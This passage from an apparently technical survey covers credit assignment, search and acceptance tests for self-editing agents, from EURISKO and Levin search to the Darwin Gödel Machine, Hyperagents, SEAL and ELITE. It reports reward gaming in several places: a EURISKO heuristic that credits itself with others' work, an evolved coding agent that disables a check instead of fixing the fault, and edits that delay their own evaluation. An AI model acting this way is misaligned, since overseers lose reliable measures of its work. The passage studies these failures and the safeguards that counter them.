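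During training, the reference attempts the same tasks as the orchestrator. To keep *ũ* realistic, the estimate for each task starts from the reference's average score on that task. This average excludes the run being assessed and is weighted towards averages from other tasks when there is little data. Two corrections then adjust the estimate for the team's structure so far and for other features of the run.

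The anchor separates the orchestrator's skill from its luck in which task it gets. Suppose the orchestrator still behaves like the reference, so every Δℓ is zero. Its whole-run residual is then −1.51 when it succeeds on a task that the reference solves 10% of the time, but only −0.09 when it succeeds on one that the reference solves 90% of the time. The orchestrator therefore learns much more from success on the harder task.

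Each move's coefficient, which sets the size and direction of its update, combines the residuals of all the stretches that contain it:

$$\Gamma_t = \frac{2}{K} \sum_{i \le t < j} \delta_{i:j}, \qquad K = \frac{T(T+1)}{2}$$

where *T* is the number of moves and *K* is the number of stretches. A negative coefficient makes the move more likely, and a positive one makes it less likely.

In a successful run of two edits, again with every Δℓ at zero, the estimate might start at 1.4, drop to 1.0 after a poor first edit, and end at 2.0 because the second edit makes the task succeed. The residuals are then 0.4 for the first edit, −1.0 for the second and −0.6 for the whole run. The coefficient is ⅔ × (0.4 − 0.6), or −0.13, for the first edit and ⅔ × (−1.0 − 0.6), or −1.07, for the second, so the second edit gets eight times as much credit.

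This split is accurate only if the estimate in the middle of the run is accurate. If the estimate had stayed at 1.4 after the first edit, the second would have received twice as much credit just for coming later. The starting anchors are at least informative. Before a run began, they ranked an eventual success above an eventual failure 81% of the time, compared with 51%, about chance, for the average for the task's whole family.

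*EvoSteer* also compared anchored trajectory balance with four other losses, keeping the rest of the system the same. PPO trains a second network to predict reward, while GRPO compares several attempts at the same task and gives every move in an attempt the same credit. The other two were trajectory-balance losses that learn their starting value instead of measuring it. Anchored trajectory balance scored between 3.17 and 8.81 points higher, on average, across the six benchmarks that supplied the training tasks. Replacing the measured anchor with a learned number lowered the score by 6.59 points. Because only the loss changed, the comparison is good evidence for this way of assigning credit, at least in this system.

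The theory behind the loss is less secure, because the proof that it leads to the target assumes that each state has a single estimate, whichever run passes through it. Leaving out the run being assessed breaks that assumption, since two runs through the same state can then have different estimates. The frozen reference also limits which edits the orchestrator can discover, because edits that the reference almost never makes will rarely come up in training. The loss also has no discount, so a useless edit carries no penalty until the run approaches its budget.

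### Rewarding a model for its own training data

One way to avoid sharing a reward is to test each edit separately. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) does this with SEAL, a method in which a language model writes text for its own further training. The model reads a passage and writes a "self-edit", such as a list of statements that follow from the passage. A fixed training program fine-tunes the model on the self-edit. The updated model then answers questions about the passage without seeing it, and its accuracy determines the reward for the self-edit.

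An outer loop of reinforcement learning teaches the model to write better self-edits. Zweiger and colleagues found PPO and GRPO unstable here, so they used a simpler method. The model writes several self-edits for each passage, the program tries each one separately, and the model trains on the one that helped most. A self-edit's reward depends on the weights it changes, so results from an older version of the model may not apply to a newer one. Zweiger and colleagues therefore collected new results from the current model.

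They tested the method with Qwen2.5-7B on SQuAD, a set of passages with questions:

| What the model trained on | Accuracy after one passage | Accuracy after 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| The passage and its own statements, before reinforcement learning | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| The passage and statements written by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
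| The passage and its own statements, after reinforcement learning | 47.0% | 43.8% |

Learning to write self-edits raised the score in the single-passage test by 7.3 points, to just above the score with data from GPT-4.1, a much larger model. The lead was wider with 200 passages, even though the model had learned from rewards for one passage at a time.

In a second experiment, a model with about a billion weights chose how to train itself on visual puzzles from the ARC benchmark. Each self-edit specified settings such as the learning rate and whether to add rotated copies of the examples. After reinforcement learning, 72.5% of its self-edits led to a correct answer, compared with 20% before. The test covered only five self-edits for each of eight puzzles, and the researchers had picked puzzles that the model could solve with good settings. With the best settings designed by people, the model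 solved all eight.

SEAL's main weakness appears when self-edits accumulate. Zweiger and colleagues updated one model on a stream of passages and retested it on the earlier ones after each update. Its accuracy on earlier passages gradually fell, although it did not collapse. The reward did not discourage this, because each self-edit's reward depended only on questions about its own passage. The persistent edit that helps on the current task but slightly worsens performance on every later one has the same problem.

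The SEAL paper suggests penalising any drop in performance on earlier tasks. That would require more testing, and SEAL is already slow. Each self-edit takes 30 to 45 seconds to evaluate, because the program has to fine-tune and test a whole model. One round of 50 passages with five self-edits each would take two to three hours if the evaluations ran one after another.

### When edits earn credit without helping

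EURISKO, a program from around 1980, shows how credit can be misassigned when edits can also change the records used to assign it. *EURISKO*, Lenat's 1983 paper on the program, describes a collection of heuristics, or rules of thumb, that could create and modify one another. Each heuristic had a worth rating of up to about 1,000 and a MyCreator slot that recorded the person or heuristic that had made it. According to the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko the Computer with a Mind of Its Own*, these slots all held Lenat's name at first, but more and more of them held the names of heuristics as the program ran.

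One new heuristic rose to the top of EURISKO's ratings without discovering anything, by inserting its own name as the creator of other useful heuristics. According to the entry on EURISKO at LessWrong, an online forum, this would cause the program to use it more often. It required no intention to cheat, because EURISKO generated many variants and its rating system promoted whichever ones collected credit.

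EURISKO also assigned credit wrongly in more ordinary ways. When it designed fleets for a space-combat game, its rating for energy guns fell from 500 to 100 because ships could carry enough armour to make the guns useless. From the guns' poor record, the program derived the rule that a weapon unable to hit at long range is probably not worth having in large numbers. Lenat thought the rule was good but noted that range had not been the guns' main problem.

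For much of this period, Lenat himself was the safeguard. He reviewed the results after every 12 hours or so of machine time, removing heuristics he thought invalid and rewarding those he liked. At that pace, EURISKO's 1,300 hours on the game allowed about a hundred reviews. An ordinary software safeguard would not have been enough, because the heuristics could change EURISKO's code. The eventual solution was a small layer of code that no heuristic could modify, an early example of a fixed core.

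The protected event log described earlier guards against this kind of false credit. In EvoSteer, the training program calculates credit from logged moves and a final score, so a skill cannot record another skill's work as its own. But a useless edit can still receive credit if it often happens to come just before a useful one. A small penalty for each edit would discourage this, as does discounting. With a discount factor of 0.9, an edit that changes nothing loses a tenth of the value.

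A more direct check is to run the same task with and without the edit. EvoSteer does this for new skills by starting a pair of runs and giving the skill to the sub-agent in only one of them. If both succeed or both fail, the pair doesn't count for or against the skill. The comparison takes a lot of compute, but it measures the difference the edit made.

Even a fair comparison can reward an edit for exploiting the scoring rule. In EURISKO's game, a hit on a ship's crew cut the number of people aboard to the next lower power of ten. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and put 101 aboard, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough. Its fleets won the national tournament in 1981 and 1982. Lenat described its discoveries as loopholes in the game's rules, with little application to real naval design.

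SEAL could run into a similar problem. It needs questions for every passage, and Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write its own. The model might then learn to write easy questions, which would raise its reward without it learning more from the passage. Letting it write practice questions is reasonable, but the reward should also depend on questions that it cannot influence. The problem is harder when an agent can alter its own utility function, the measure of what it is trying to achieve.

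## Searching for useful edits

Reward can reinforce an edit only after the agent has tried it, and there are far too many possible edits to try them all. A control graph with *n* nodes has *n*(*n* − 1) possible edges between different nodes. Each edge is either present or absent, so the number of wirings is

$$2^{n(n-1)}$$

The three nodes Search, Solve and Check can be wired in 64 ways, as before, but six nodes can be wired in 2³⁰ ways, or about 1.07 billion. Testing them all at one per second would take 34 years, and a realistic test of a language-model team takes much longer than a second. If each of the six nodes could also have any of three roles and run on any of four models, there would be about three million times as many designs. Free-form code allows an unlimited number of designs, because a program can always get longer. A practical search can test only a tiny fraction of these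 designs, so it needs a way to guess which are worth testing.

### Trying short, fast programs first

Levin search, which the computer scientist Leonid Levin published in 1973, assumes very little about the problem. The designer supplies a set of basic instructions and a probability for each. A program's probability is the product of its instructions' probabilities, so long programs are usually improbable. The search proceeds in phases. In a phase of size *F*, it runs every program *q* whose probability *D*(*q*) is at least 1/*F*, and stops each one after

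$$\frac{D(q)\,F}{c}$$

steps, where *c* is a constant. If no program solves the problem, *F* doubles and the next phase begins. A program with a probability of 1 in 1,000 that needs 1,000 steps therefore gets enough time in the same phase as one with a probability of 1 in 100 that needs 10,000. The time limit also stops programs that would loop forever. For a broad class of problems, no algorithm is faster by more than a constant factor, but that factor can be enormous.

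Schmidhuber and colleagues tried Levin search on a maze with 952 free squares, in which the agent could sense only whether the way ahead, to the left or to the right was clear. After 97.4 million steps, the search found a four-instruction program that followed a shortest path. The program made the agent walk to the fifth opening on the left and turn left, and do this six times. Q-learning, a standard reinforcement-learning method, needed only 695,000 steps when it was given the agent's exact position. Two versions without that information failed to solve the maze in a billion steps.

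The adaptive version of Levin search learns from each success by making the instructions in the winning program more likely. If γ is the learning rate, an instruction's probability *P* at its place in the program changes to

$$P + \gamma(1 - P)$$

and the alternatives at that place shrink to (1 − γ)*P*. With γ at 0.45, an instruction that starts at 1/9 moves up to 0.51. The probability of a program with four such instructions rises from 1 in 6,561 to about 1 in 15.

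In a second maze, ordinary Levin search took 27.8 million steps to find all seven goals in the hardest set, including 17.3 million for the last goal alone. The adaptive version looked for the goals in order of distance and used the success-story algorithm to undo unhelpful changes. It found all seven in 405,000 steps, nearly 70 times fewer than ordinary search. When it did not undo changes, it took 650,000 steps. These figures use the best learning rate for each variant.

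Keeping what the agent had learned from smaller sets of goals cut the total further, to 230,000 steps. But this transfer can also slow the agent down. After training on the first four goals, it took 345,000 steps to find a set of five, compared with 237,000 when it started from scratch, because its probabilities had become too specialised.

Levin search suits an agent with few instructions, short solutions and tests that take almost no time or money. A step in these mazes was a simulated move or turn. Testing a language-model agent can take minutes and cost money, so a search over such agents is limited to dozens or hundreds of tests.

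### Adjusting the probability of each edge

When designers know which nodes they want but not how to connect them, they can search over the probability of each connection instead of over whole graphs. *GPTSwarm* (Zhuge, Wang and colleagues, 2024) does this for teams of language-model agents. It keeps the connections inside each agent fixed and gives each possible edge between agents a probability of being present. Six agents would need 30 probabilities rather than a list of about a billion graphs.

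*Rethinking the Evaluation of Efficiency Methods for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the procedure. Every edge starts with a 0.5 probability of being included. In each round, the program includes each edge at random according to its probability, runs the resulting team on a batch of questions and scores the answers. It then adjusts the probabilities to favour edges that tended to appear in higher-scoring teams.

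The calculation for a single edge shows how this works. Suppose the average reward is 0.8 with the edge and 0.6 without it. If the edge is present with probability *p*, the expected reward *J* and its gradient are

$$J(p) = 0.8p + 0.6(1-p), \qquad \frac{dJ}{dp} = 0.2$$

The gradient is positive, so *p* should rise. But the program doesn't have the two averages, so it must estimate the gradient from the teams it runs. It stores *p* as σ(θ), where θ can be any number and σ converts it to a probability. The gradient with respect to θ is 0.2*p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.05 when *p* is 0.5. REINFORCE, the standard estimator, gives 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 for a team with the edge and −0.6 × 0.5 = −0.3 for a team without it. These average to the correct 0.05, but each is off by 0.35, so it takes about 49 teams to reduce the typical error to the size of the gradient. Subtracting the average reward of 0.7 from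 each score would make both estimates exactly 0.05, but in a larger graph the other edges would still add noise.

*Differentiable Mixture-of-Agents Incentivizes Swarm Intelligence of Large Language Models* (2026) reran GPTSwarm as a baseline with 20 sampled graphs per round and only 40 to 80 training questions. A poor result in this setup would not show that edge search fails with more data.

The method also treats the edges as independent. Suppose either of two edges helps on its own, but they cancel out when both are present. With both probabilities at 0.5, the average gradient for each is zero, and the search makes progress only if chance moves one of them away from 0.5. GPTSwarm forbids loops, so it could not build the one between Solve and Check.

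GPTSwarm may be more useful for reducing the computation a team uses than for improving its accuracy. *Multi-Agent Design* (2025), which proposes a rival method, found that edge search mainly removed edges from a fully connected graph, while better prompts improved performance more. Later, *Generalizing Test-time Compute-optimal Scaling as an Optimizable Graph* (2025) introduced a method that searches over each node's role and model as well as the edges, under a fixed budget. It uses a language model's written feedback instead of the numerical gradient.

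### Searching a tree of workflows

A language model can also propose the edits. In their survey, Ren and colleagues argue that this greatly reduces the search space, because earlier systems had to search through low-level code or raw network weights.

*AFlow* (2024) combines such proposals with Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from game-playing programs. Each node of the search tree is a complete workflow, and each branch is an edit to its code. The search selects a workflow, prompts a language model to modify it, runs the new version on a set of validation questions, and records the score and what changed. When it returns to a workflow, it gives the model the record of which edits helped or failed there.

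Always choosing the highest scorer could trap the search in a design that scores well early but has no room to improve. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) describes a selection rule, based on AFlow's, that picks from the original workflow and the three best so far. The rule mixes a uniform random choice with one weighted by score, so the search can return to the original in any round.

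AFlow's reusable operators also narrow the search. *A^2Flow* (2025) explains that they package common patterns such as reviewing an answer, revising it or combining several attempts. *Bilevel Optimization of Agent Skills via Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) instead separates searching for a skill's structure from refining its content.

Tree search makes sense when an agent will face many problems of the same kind and the designer has scored examples. It can be fairly cheap. *Designing Domain-Specific Agents via Hierarchical Task Abstraction Mechanism* (2025) reports that a run of 20 rounds cost about $44 and produced a workflow that drafts, refines and then verifies an answer. The language model that proposes the edits doesn't change during the search, so it gets no better at proposing them.

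### Archives of agents that rewrite themselves

The Darwin Gödel Machine removes part of that limit by having the agent edit its own code. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, began with one simple coding agent that could run shell commands and view or replace files. Each round of the search has four steps:

1. The search program picks a parent from an archive of agents.
2. The parent's records of past tasks go to a language model, which proposes one new feature.
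3. The parent writes that feature into a copy of its own code.
4. The search program tests the new agent and adds it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

A new agent doesn't have to beat its parent to enter the archive. On SWE-bench, two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their parents. A search that kept only improvements would have discarded both.

The choice of parent favours high scores and few previous children. In *Hyperagents*, a later project with the same lead author, Zhang and colleagues give the formula for a similar rule:

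$$w_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-10(\alpha_i - \alpha_{\text{mid}})}} \times \frac{1}{1 + n_i}$$

Here αᵢ is an agent's score, α_mid is the average of the top three scores and nᵢ is the number of working children the agent has produced. Its chance of selection is proportional to its weight, wᵢ. If α_mid is 0.48, an agent that scores 0.50 and has nine children gets a weight of 0.055, while one that scores 0.30 and has no children gets 0.142. The search is therefore more than twice as likely to pick the lower-scoring agent.

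After 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved had risen from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a benchmark with several programming languages. The underlying language model stayed the same, but the agents had given themselves more precise editing tools and had learned to make several attempts at a task and use a model to pick the best. Some of the gain carried over to other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was not used in the search, the starting agent solved 19% of the SWE-bench tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5%.

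A search that tests many agents will find some that scored well by luck. Suppose it tries 99 edits that make no difference and keeps each one that beats the best score so far. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, calculate that, if the errors are independent, the search will accept about four edits and the final score will appear to improve by 2.5 standard deviations. For an agent that solves half of 60 tasks, that is an apparent gain of 16 percentage points.

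The same problem appears in a milder form on Polyglot, where the score rose by 24 points on the 50 tasks used in the search but by only 16.5 on the full benchmark. The 30-point gain on SWE-bench is probably too large to be luck alone, and the results with other models support this conclusion.

These archives suit problems where useful edits build on one another and a reliable test exists. They are slow to build, and one SWE-bench run took about two weeks. They also select for whatever the test measures. In a side experiment, one evolved agent raised its score by disabling a check instead of fixing the fault it was meant to detect.

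### Making the editor editable

The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on agents getting better at editing themselves as they get better at their task. This should happen when the task is coding, because editing an agent is also a coding task, but an agent that gets better at reviewing research papers may not get better at editing itself. Zhang and colleagues therefore made the editing procedure itself editable in *Hyperagents*.

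They tested this in four domains. The first was Polyglot, where the results were similar to the Darwin Gödel Machine's. The second was predicting whether a conference had accepted a paper, and the third was writing reward functions to train a simulated four-legged robot. They held back the fourth, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems, to test whether a better editor would transfer. The table shows median results from five runs on test tasks that the search had not used.

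| System | Accuracy on paper decisions | Robot score |
|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 0% | 0.060 |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0% | 0.000 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted to each domain by hand | 59% | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents with the editor frozen | 0% | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0% | 0.116 |
| Hyperagents | 71% | 0.372 |

The initial agent failed on papers because its answers were in the wrong format, so a score of 0% does not mean the model knew nothing about them, and part of the improvement came from fixing the format. Results also varied widely around the medians. Without an archive, the 95% confidence interval for accuracy on papers ran from 0% to 56%.

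Hyperagents did clearly better than the versions with a frozen editor or no archive, but their lead over the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine was not statistically significant. In practice, an editable editor may be useful because it saves engineers from adapting the system to each new domain.

In the transfer test, the researchers took agents that had evolved on tasks involving papers and robots and gave them 50 rounds to produce a mathematics grader. They froze the editors so that any benefit would come from what the editors had already learned. The best graders reached a median accuracy of 63%. Agents from the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine stayed at 0%, as did the initial agent. The successful editors had written tools to track scores across generations and a memory to record which changes had worked and why.

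### Choosing edits without running the benchmark

Testing each new agent on real tasks uses most of the resources in an archive search. In *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026) asked whether a search could work without those tests. In each round of their method, ELITE, a language model suggests seven improvements to the current agent and implements each one separately. It then reads the resulting code, classifies the changes as complementary, redundant or conflicting, and writes a compatible selection into a single new agent. Scripts check that the new agent runs and can call its tools, but nothing checks whether it solves tasks better.

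Ren and colleagues compared ELITE with the Darwin Gödel Machine and the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which scores an agent partly by how well its descendants perform. All three started with the same agent and used the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The results are averages of three runs.

| Method | Task runs during search | Hours | Cost | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
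| Initial agent | – | – | – | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 810 | 43.2 | $45 | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 800 | 15.7 | $30 | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% |
| ELITE | 0 | 4.9 | $8 | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% |

ELITE nearly matched the other two methods on SWE-bench Pro, even though those two had used the benchmark's 60 tasks to guide their search. On the two benchmarks that none of the methods had used, ELITE improved by 9.3 and 5.3 points while the other two barely changed. Repeatedly selecting for one set of tasks probably favored behaviors that were useful mainly on those tasks.

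The savings come with a risk that a harmful edit will go unnoticed. When the researchers later tested the successive agents from one run, the score had risen from 60% to 86.7% but had fallen twice along the way. ELITE had accepted both worse agents. It keeps only one line of descent, so a bad edit affects every later agent unless another edit repairs it. A single edit can do a lot of damage. In the first successful round, six of the seven trial versions solved between 77% and 83% of the tasks, and the seventh solved 3%.

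Without the basic checks, the average across the three benchmarks fell from 76.1% to 52.0%, below the initial agent's score. Testing is also still useful when only one benchmark matters. A variant that ran all seven versions on 30 tasks and kept the best reached 91.7% on SWE-bench Pro, though in a single run. ELITE therefore makes the most sense when tests are expensive and the language model can understand the code it is editing. Someone should still test the final agent before using it.

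### Whether a better editor has been shown

A self-editing agent's score can rise a lot without the agent getting better at editing. Chen and colleagues examined how well researchers separate higher scores from better editing, which is difficult because the editor and the agent it works on usually change together. In their example, agents A and B both score zero, but any editor can add 0.1 to A and 0.8 to B. If the old editor works on A and the new one on B, the new editor looks better by 0.7 even though both editors are equally good.

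The remedy is a swap test, which gives the old and new editors the same starting agent and the same budget, then compares the agents they produce. Chen and colleagues searched for papers on recursive self-improvement posted up to 17 October 2026 and found 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving. Of these, 26 claim a better editor and 23 report some related comparison, which nearly always favours the new method. Only four report a swap test.

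The newer editor did better in three of those four tests. In one, MetaRSI's updated editor added 7.2 points to a system's score, compared with 4.9 for the original editor. The fourth test gave mixed results. The improved editor in a system called STOP helped with GPT-4 but not with GPT-3.5 or Mixtral. A separate comparison, in a system called AIDE², pitted an editor discovered by search against one designed by people. Their final scores were 0.780 and 0.782, respectively, and AIDE²'s developers called the result inconclusive.

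The Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents experiments compared a full run with one in which the editor was frozen. This comparison shows whether letting the editor change improves results over the whole run. The two runs soon produce different agents, so it does not show whether a later editor would beat an earlier one on the same agent.

Chen and colleagues also did not count the Hyperagents transfer test as a swap test, because it moved the evolved task-solving code along with the editor. In the version of *Hyperagents* dated 3 November 2026, Zhang and colleagues address this objection by moving each part separately. With the original task-solving code, the evolved editor improved accuracy on mathematics grading by 62 points in 50 rounds, while the initial editor's median improvement was zero. Moving only the task-solving code gave 10 points.

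This is good evidence that the editor had improved, but the size of the gap may be misleading. The initial mathematics grader, like the initial paper reviewer, scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format. Some of the 62 points therefore came from getting past this formatting problem, which the initial editor usually failed to do. The two editors may also have used different amounts of computing power, even though they ran for the same number of rounds.

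The advantage was much smaller in a longer experiment where the editors could keep changing. After 200 rounds, agents that started with the evolved code reached 64% and those that started from scratch reached 61%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The evolved editor seems to have sped up progress without clearly raising the final level. To show that editors keep getting better at improving their successors, researchers would have to repeat the swap test over several generations and find a growing advantage.

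## Keeping or undoing an edit on the evidence of reward

A search finds edits that help, edits that do nothing and edits that scored well only by luck. The agent decides which to keep using a rule called an acceptance test. The usual rule is to keep an edit if the agent's score on a small set of problems goes up. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) measured how often that rule goes wrong.

The experiments used small language models that solved school mathematics problems, and each edit changed a model's standing instructions. A program scored every edit on the same 40 problems, and a separate set of 120 was used to check whether the edit had helped. In one experiment, no edit could bring a real improvement, but the rule still accepted 13 to 21 edits per run. At least 72% of these brought no gain on the separate problems, and the weakest agent's score fell by 4.9 percentage points.

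Two main methods do better. The success-story algorithm of the 1990s tracks the agent's reward for the rest of its life and undoes edits that have not increased it. EvoSteer's sequential sign test runs the same tasks with and without an edit and decides only once the difference is too large to be explained by chance.

### The success-story algorithm

Schmidhuber and colleagues designed the algorithm for an agent that lives one continuous life, in which nobody resets the clock or replays a task. It keeps its records on a stack, a list that grows and shrinks only at the top. Before each edit, the program saves a copy of the parts of the policy that the edit will change. The stack also holds tags, each of which records a time and the total reward up to then. From time to time the program runs the test:

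1. If the stack has no tags, add one for the current moment and stop.
2. Otherwise, calculate the reward per step since the top tag and since the tag below it. If there is no tag below, use the start of the agent's life.
3. If the rate since the top tag is higher, keep all the edits, add a new tag and stop.
4. If it is not higher, restore the policy from the copies saved above the top tag, remove that tag and go back to step 1.

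Let *R*(*t*) be the total reward up to time *t*, and let *t*₁, *t*₂ and so on up to *t*_V be the times on the surviving tags, oldest first. When the test stops, they satisfy

$$\frac{R(t)}{t} < \frac{R(t)-R(t_1)}{t-t_1} < \frac{R(t)-R(t_2)}{t-t_2} < \dots < \frac{R(t)-R(t_V)}{t-t_V}$$

Each surviving tag therefore marks a point after which the agent has earned reward faster than before. The measured time includes learning and testing, so a slow learning method must increase reward enough to make up for the time it takes.

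The inequalities describe only past reward, so until the next test the algorithm assumes that edits that have helped so far will keep helping. It has only one stretch of experience from which to judge each edit. Schmidhuber and colleagues do not promise that reward will keep rising or that the agent will find the best policy. If reward falls steadily whatever the agent does, the test removes every edit. The algorithm can still work with negative rewards. In a pursuit game where three agents each lost a point when caught, all three agents' stacks of edits grew as their losses became rarer.

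### A worked case

Suppose the agent's first tag is at time 100, when its total reward is 10, and edit A comes right after it. The second tag is at time 200, when the total is 30, and edit B follows it. The program runs the test at time 300, when the total is 45.

The reward per step is (45 − 30)/100, or 0.15, since B and (45 − 10)/200, or 0.175, since A. The rate since B is lower, so the program undoes B and removes its tag. It then compares the rate since A with the rate over the agent's whole life, which is 45/300, or 0.15. The rate since A is higher, so the program keeps A and adds a new tag at time 300.

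B might have been kept if A, the edit before it, had helped less. The agent earned a reward of 0.1 per step before A, 0.2 between A and B, and 0.15 after B. It was still doing better after B than before A, but the test compares the reward after B with the reward in the period just before it, and by that standard B looks harmful.

If the agent earned nothing after time 300, a later test at time 450 would show a reward rate of 0.1 both since A and over the agent's whole life, and the program would undo A too. It would do so even if the rewards had stopped for some outside reason. Schmidhuber and colleagues accept this, and write that no change is "safe forever".

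In the maze experiments with adaptive Levin search, the test discarded most changes. The learner ended with 61 changes still in effect when it used the test and 377 when it didn't. When it carried its probabilities over from one set of goals to the next, it ended with 63 changes with the test and 996 without it. Some of the discarded changes had once been useful. After the learner found the fifth goal, its probabilities fitted that goal's shortest solution so closely that it had trouble finding the sixth. As time passed without reward, the test undid recent changes until the inequalities held again, and the learner then found the sixth goal faster.

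The test also made the learner easier to set up. The learner with the test solved every task at every learning rate the researchers tried, from 0.01 to 0.95, while the version that carried its probabilities over without the test worked well only at low rates.

### A learner that edits its own instruction probabilities

Adaptive Levin search changes the policy in one fixed way, but Schmidhuber and colleagues also built a learner that had to work out its own editing strategy. Its policy was a row of 50 cells, each with a probability for every number from 0 to 6. As a pointer moved along the row, the learner drew numbers according to these probabilities and read them as instructions or their arguments.

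Four of the seven instructions added, subtracted, multiplied or copied numbers in a small memory, and a fifth sent the pointer back to the first cell. The other two managed the learner's edits. IncProb raised a chosen probability by 15% and rescaled the other probabilities in that cell. EndSelfMod ended a batch of edits and switched IncProb off until the learner had earned more rewards. The program then ran the success-story test.

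All probabilities started equal, so the first edits were random. But IncProb, like incP in the maze-running agent described earlier, could raise its own probability and that of the details that determined which cell it changed. No probability could fall below 0.001, so the learner could never rule out an instruction completely.

The learner had to calculate functions of numbers placed in its memory, and it earned a reward of 1 for each answer within 0.0001 of the right one. It began with *x* + *y*. As its rewards improved, the researchers phased in *x* + *y* − *z*, then the square, fourth power and eighth power of that expression.

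After about 940 million instruction cycles, or 100 million attempts, the learner could calculate the eighth power almost perfectly. Its final program used two subtractions, three multiplications and a jump back to the start. Random search would have needed about 10¹⁷ attempts. But this comparison does not isolate the benefit of self-modification, because the learner had easier functions to learn from first and random search would not have.

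Over its life the learner made about 500,000 self-modifications, of which about 200 were still valid at the end. It sharply increased its use of IncProb soon after the start and cut back again near the end. Schmidhuber and colleagues suggest that it had learned there was little left to learn. They also say it is hard to tell how much the learner was using its self-modifying instructions to learn how to use them. Most of the probabilities in the final program had reached 0.994, the highest value the rules allowed, so the learner rarely drew any other instruction, which may be a simpler explanation for the late fall in its use of IncProb.

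### Choosing when to face the test

The learner partly controlled when the program tested its edits. In the general design, a number attached to EndSelfMod sets how many more rewards must arrive before the test. In the function-learning experiment, the researchers fixed the wait at five rewards, but the learner still chose when to close each batch of edits, and the program could not test a batch before then.

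This freedom is useful because an edit may take a while to increase reward. In the worked case, suppose B had started to bring in 0.3 per step from time 300 onwards. A test at time 300 would still have undone it. By time 400 the total reward would have been 75, and the average per step would have been 0.225 since B, 0.217 since A and 0.188 over the whole life, so a test then would have kept B. The right delay varies from edit to edit, which is a reason to let the agent learn it. Schmidhuber (2011) writes in *Lifelong Credit Assignment with the Success-Story Algorithm* that an agent of this kind learns to extend its evaluations until the reward statistics are reliable.

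The same freedom can also keep bad edits in place for longer. The 1997 paper notes that a learner's own edits can "temporarily protect" it from evaluation. The damage is limited because the learner can't use IncProb while it waits, and because the evaluation includes the time spent waiting, so a long unproductive wait counts against the edits.

This design still has a gap. The test comes only after a certain number of rewards, so an edit that stopped the learner from earning any would also delay the test that should remove it. The minimum probability of 0.001 means the learner may eventually find a reward by chance, but that could take a very long time. It would be safer to let the agent request an early test and to have a timer in the fixed core force one after a set period.

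### A follow-up in larger worlds

*Learning to learn with active adaptive perception* describes learners of this kind that could also consult and change a neural network. The researchers tested them in mazes of 13 by 13 squares for up to 80 million steps, with no time limit to free a learner that got stuck. In these learners, the instruction that ended a batch of edits immediately ran the success-story test.

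In the difficult mazes, a learner that could change only its instruction probabilities eventually earned reward at 2% to 2.5% of the best possible rate. A learner that could also adjust a small network reached 8% to 10%. The best version used DRQN, an established reinforcement-learning method whose network has a memory, and reached 40% to 50%. It learned to rely on DRQN near the goal and to ignore it in misleading corridors.

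Most of that gain probably came from DRQN, which reached about 40% on its own. The difference between DRQN alone and the self-modifying version was not statistically significant, and DRQN alone did best in the easy mazes. But the self-modifying version got stuck less often, significantly so in the mazes with random starting points.

The researchers also recorded when each surviving edit had been made. The number of surviving edits jumped at the very end of the learners' lives, because the test had not yet had time to remove the newest edits that would fail it. Anyone who stops such an agent and puts it to use will therefore get some edits that have hardly been tested.

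The test also evaluates a whole batch of edits at once, so a harmful edit can survive if a helpful one in the same batch outweighs it. If one edit adds 0.05 to the reward per step and another takes away 0.01, the test keeps both. According to the paper, some learners may have accumulated unhelpful network parts in this way. Another weakness is that the stack of stored edits can grow without limit.

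In the version with DRQN, undoing a batch did not fully restore the old controller. The stack did not record changes made by ordinary training of the network, so the program could restore the old instruction probabilities but not the old network weights.

### Running the task with and without the edit

*EvoSteer* uses the paired runs described earlier as evidence. Only one run in each pair has the new skill, and the frozen reference model makes the later choices in both. A pair counts as a win if only the run with the skill succeeds, and as a loss if only the run without it succeeds.

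If the skill makes no difference, a win is as likely as a loss, and the results should look like tosses of a fair coin. With *W* wins and *L* losses, the test calculates

$$p_+ = P\{\mathrm{Bin}(W+L, \tfrac{1}{2}) \ge W\}, \qquad p_- = P\{\mathrm{Bin}(W+L, \tfrac{1}{2}) \ge L\}$$

where Bin(*n*, ½) is the number of heads in *n* fair tosses. A very small *p*₊ means that luck alone would rarely produce so many wins, so the system promotes the skill. A very small *p*₋ leads it to retire the skill. Otherwise it collects more pairs.

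Looking at the results repeatedly gives luck more chances, so the system divides a total error budget α among all its tests. Look number ℓ at candidate number *j* gets

$$\alpha_{j,\ell} = \frac{\alpha}{j(j+1)\,\ell(\ell+1)}$$

and half of this goes to each direction. These shares never add up to more than α, however many candidates and looks there are.

With a budget of 0.05, the first look at the first candidate gets 0.0125, or 0.00625 in each direction. Ten wins and no losses are enough to pass, since they give a *p*₊ of 0.001. Nine wins and one loss give 0.0107, which is too high, but the candidate is tested again when more results come in. The threshold for the second look is stricter, at 0.0021, but three more wins in a row would bring *p*₊ down to 0.0017 and the system would promote the skill. Later candidates face stricter thresholds, and the tenth would need 14 straight wins to pass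 at its first look.

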